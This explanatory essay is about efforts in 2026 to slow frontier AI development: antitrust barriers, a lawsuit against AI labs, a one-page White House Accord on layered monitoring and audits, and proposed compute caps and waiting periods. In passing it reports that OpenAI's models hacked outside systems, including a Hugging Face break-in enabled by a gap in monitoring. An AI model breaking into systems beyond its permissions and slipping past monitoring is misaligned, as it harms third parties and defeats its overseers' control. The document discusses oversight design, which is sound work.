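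Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all publicly agreed to a slowdown in principle by that night. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued against one two days earlier. Of the four lab leaders, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter, and he had gone on to build a competitor. By early December, the labs had not agreed on a shared limit to the pace of development. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each lab needs to expect the others to keep to such a limit.

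Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should set the pace. He grants that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. If every lab slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead.

### The antitrust problem

American law makes it hard for competitors to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have long held that deals between rivals to produce less are among the clearest violations. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, and the court refused to consider whether competition was itself dangerous. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully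 Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic was discussing.

Chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit six days after Amodei's September essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

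The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies had an agreement. A company can legally slow down on its own, and its rivals can follow, as long as they didn't arrange it together. Several executives praising the same essay on the same day is weak evidence of a deal, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing anything more specific.

An antitrust waiver would remove that fear, but it could also give a few dominant companies a pretext to restrict competition for their own benefit. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Alternatively, the government could set the limit. Companies are allowed to lobby together for a law, and they can't be accused of conspiring when they obey it.

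### The White House Accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Apart from the page of signatures, the Accord is one page long. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

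- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal duties, penalties or limits on the pace of development, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reduces the terms to three instructions to companies: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the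 problem as solved.

The main criticism of the Accord is that it does not change the race. A company can complete all four layers and still train its next model as fast as before, so it has no new reason to wait for others. Gan therefore expects the Accord to cause no slowdown. A signatory that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, did not sign.

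Audits could still make the race less dangerous without slowing it. For instance, an auditor who asked for a list of monitored training runs might have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. The board committee could also help, because under the Accord the people running the controls also report to directors. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

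Audits would probably help most at Meta and SpaceX, which received lower safety grades than the leaders and might one day overtake them. Audits also put in place some of what a stricter rule would need. Amodei describes placing evaluators inside companies as the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

### What a binding rule would have to check

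Inspectors would need different information depending on what a rule limits. Amodei wants a law that blocks the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model for AI research. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute developers use for research. Two of his colleagues propose a cap of 15% in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

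| Rule | What inspectors check | Estimated delay | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block dangerous models until safeguards improve | Test results and safeguards | No estimate | Followers, who can catch up while the leader waits |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research | Which models staff and agents use, and for what | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Followers, because the leader can't use its best model immediately |
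| Cap capability research at 15% of compute | What every chip is doing | About a year | Whoever has the most chips |

The delays are rough medians from the AI Futures Project. The figures for the waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

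To enforce the cap, companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capability research and 19% to serving customers. After shifting most of its research chips to other work, it devotes 19% to capability research, 51% to serving customers and 11% to safety and other research. A 15% cap on capability research would require a slightly larger cut.

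Growth in the company's total compute would gradually undo the cap's effect. If the total quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's spending has, 15% of it would match the company's original research compute in a little over a year. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold research compute at the same level. Larsen and Dean expect that a year's delay won't be enough on its own, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

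Companies could also cheat by relabelling their work. The same experiment may make a model both safer and more useful, so an auditor would have to decide whether to count it as safety or capability research. Answers that a model writes for customers can become training data for the next model, so Larsen and Dean's example apparently counts some of the compute used to serve customers as capability research. Auditors would need access to staff and records of computing jobs, and a reliable list of the company's chips, including rented ones.

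The AI Futures Project thinks the US government would need almost no preparation to require American companies to slow down. The Commerce Department showed in June 2026 how quickly it can take a finished model off the market. Checking how a company divides its chips among hundreds of experiments is much harder, so an early rule would probably be crude.

### Developers abroad

An American rule would bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX equally, so it might not change which of them arrives first. It would not apply to Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the American lead over them is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a slowdown that delayed American labs by a year would probably let a Chinese lab arrive first.

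If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might slow down too, since they benefit from the leaders' work and export controls limit their access to chips. But a lab that can't take the lead can still release a dangerous model for anyone to download a few months after an American lab trains one.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead would last, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The AI Futures Project's larger plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, which would also show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, American labs would resume research as slowly as they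 could without losing the race.

Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would keep the export controls while seeking cooperation with China, and he has welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires only a willingness to share bad news, but an agreement to limit the pace of AI development would require each government to let foreigners verify what its best labs were doing with their chips without learning enough to catch up.
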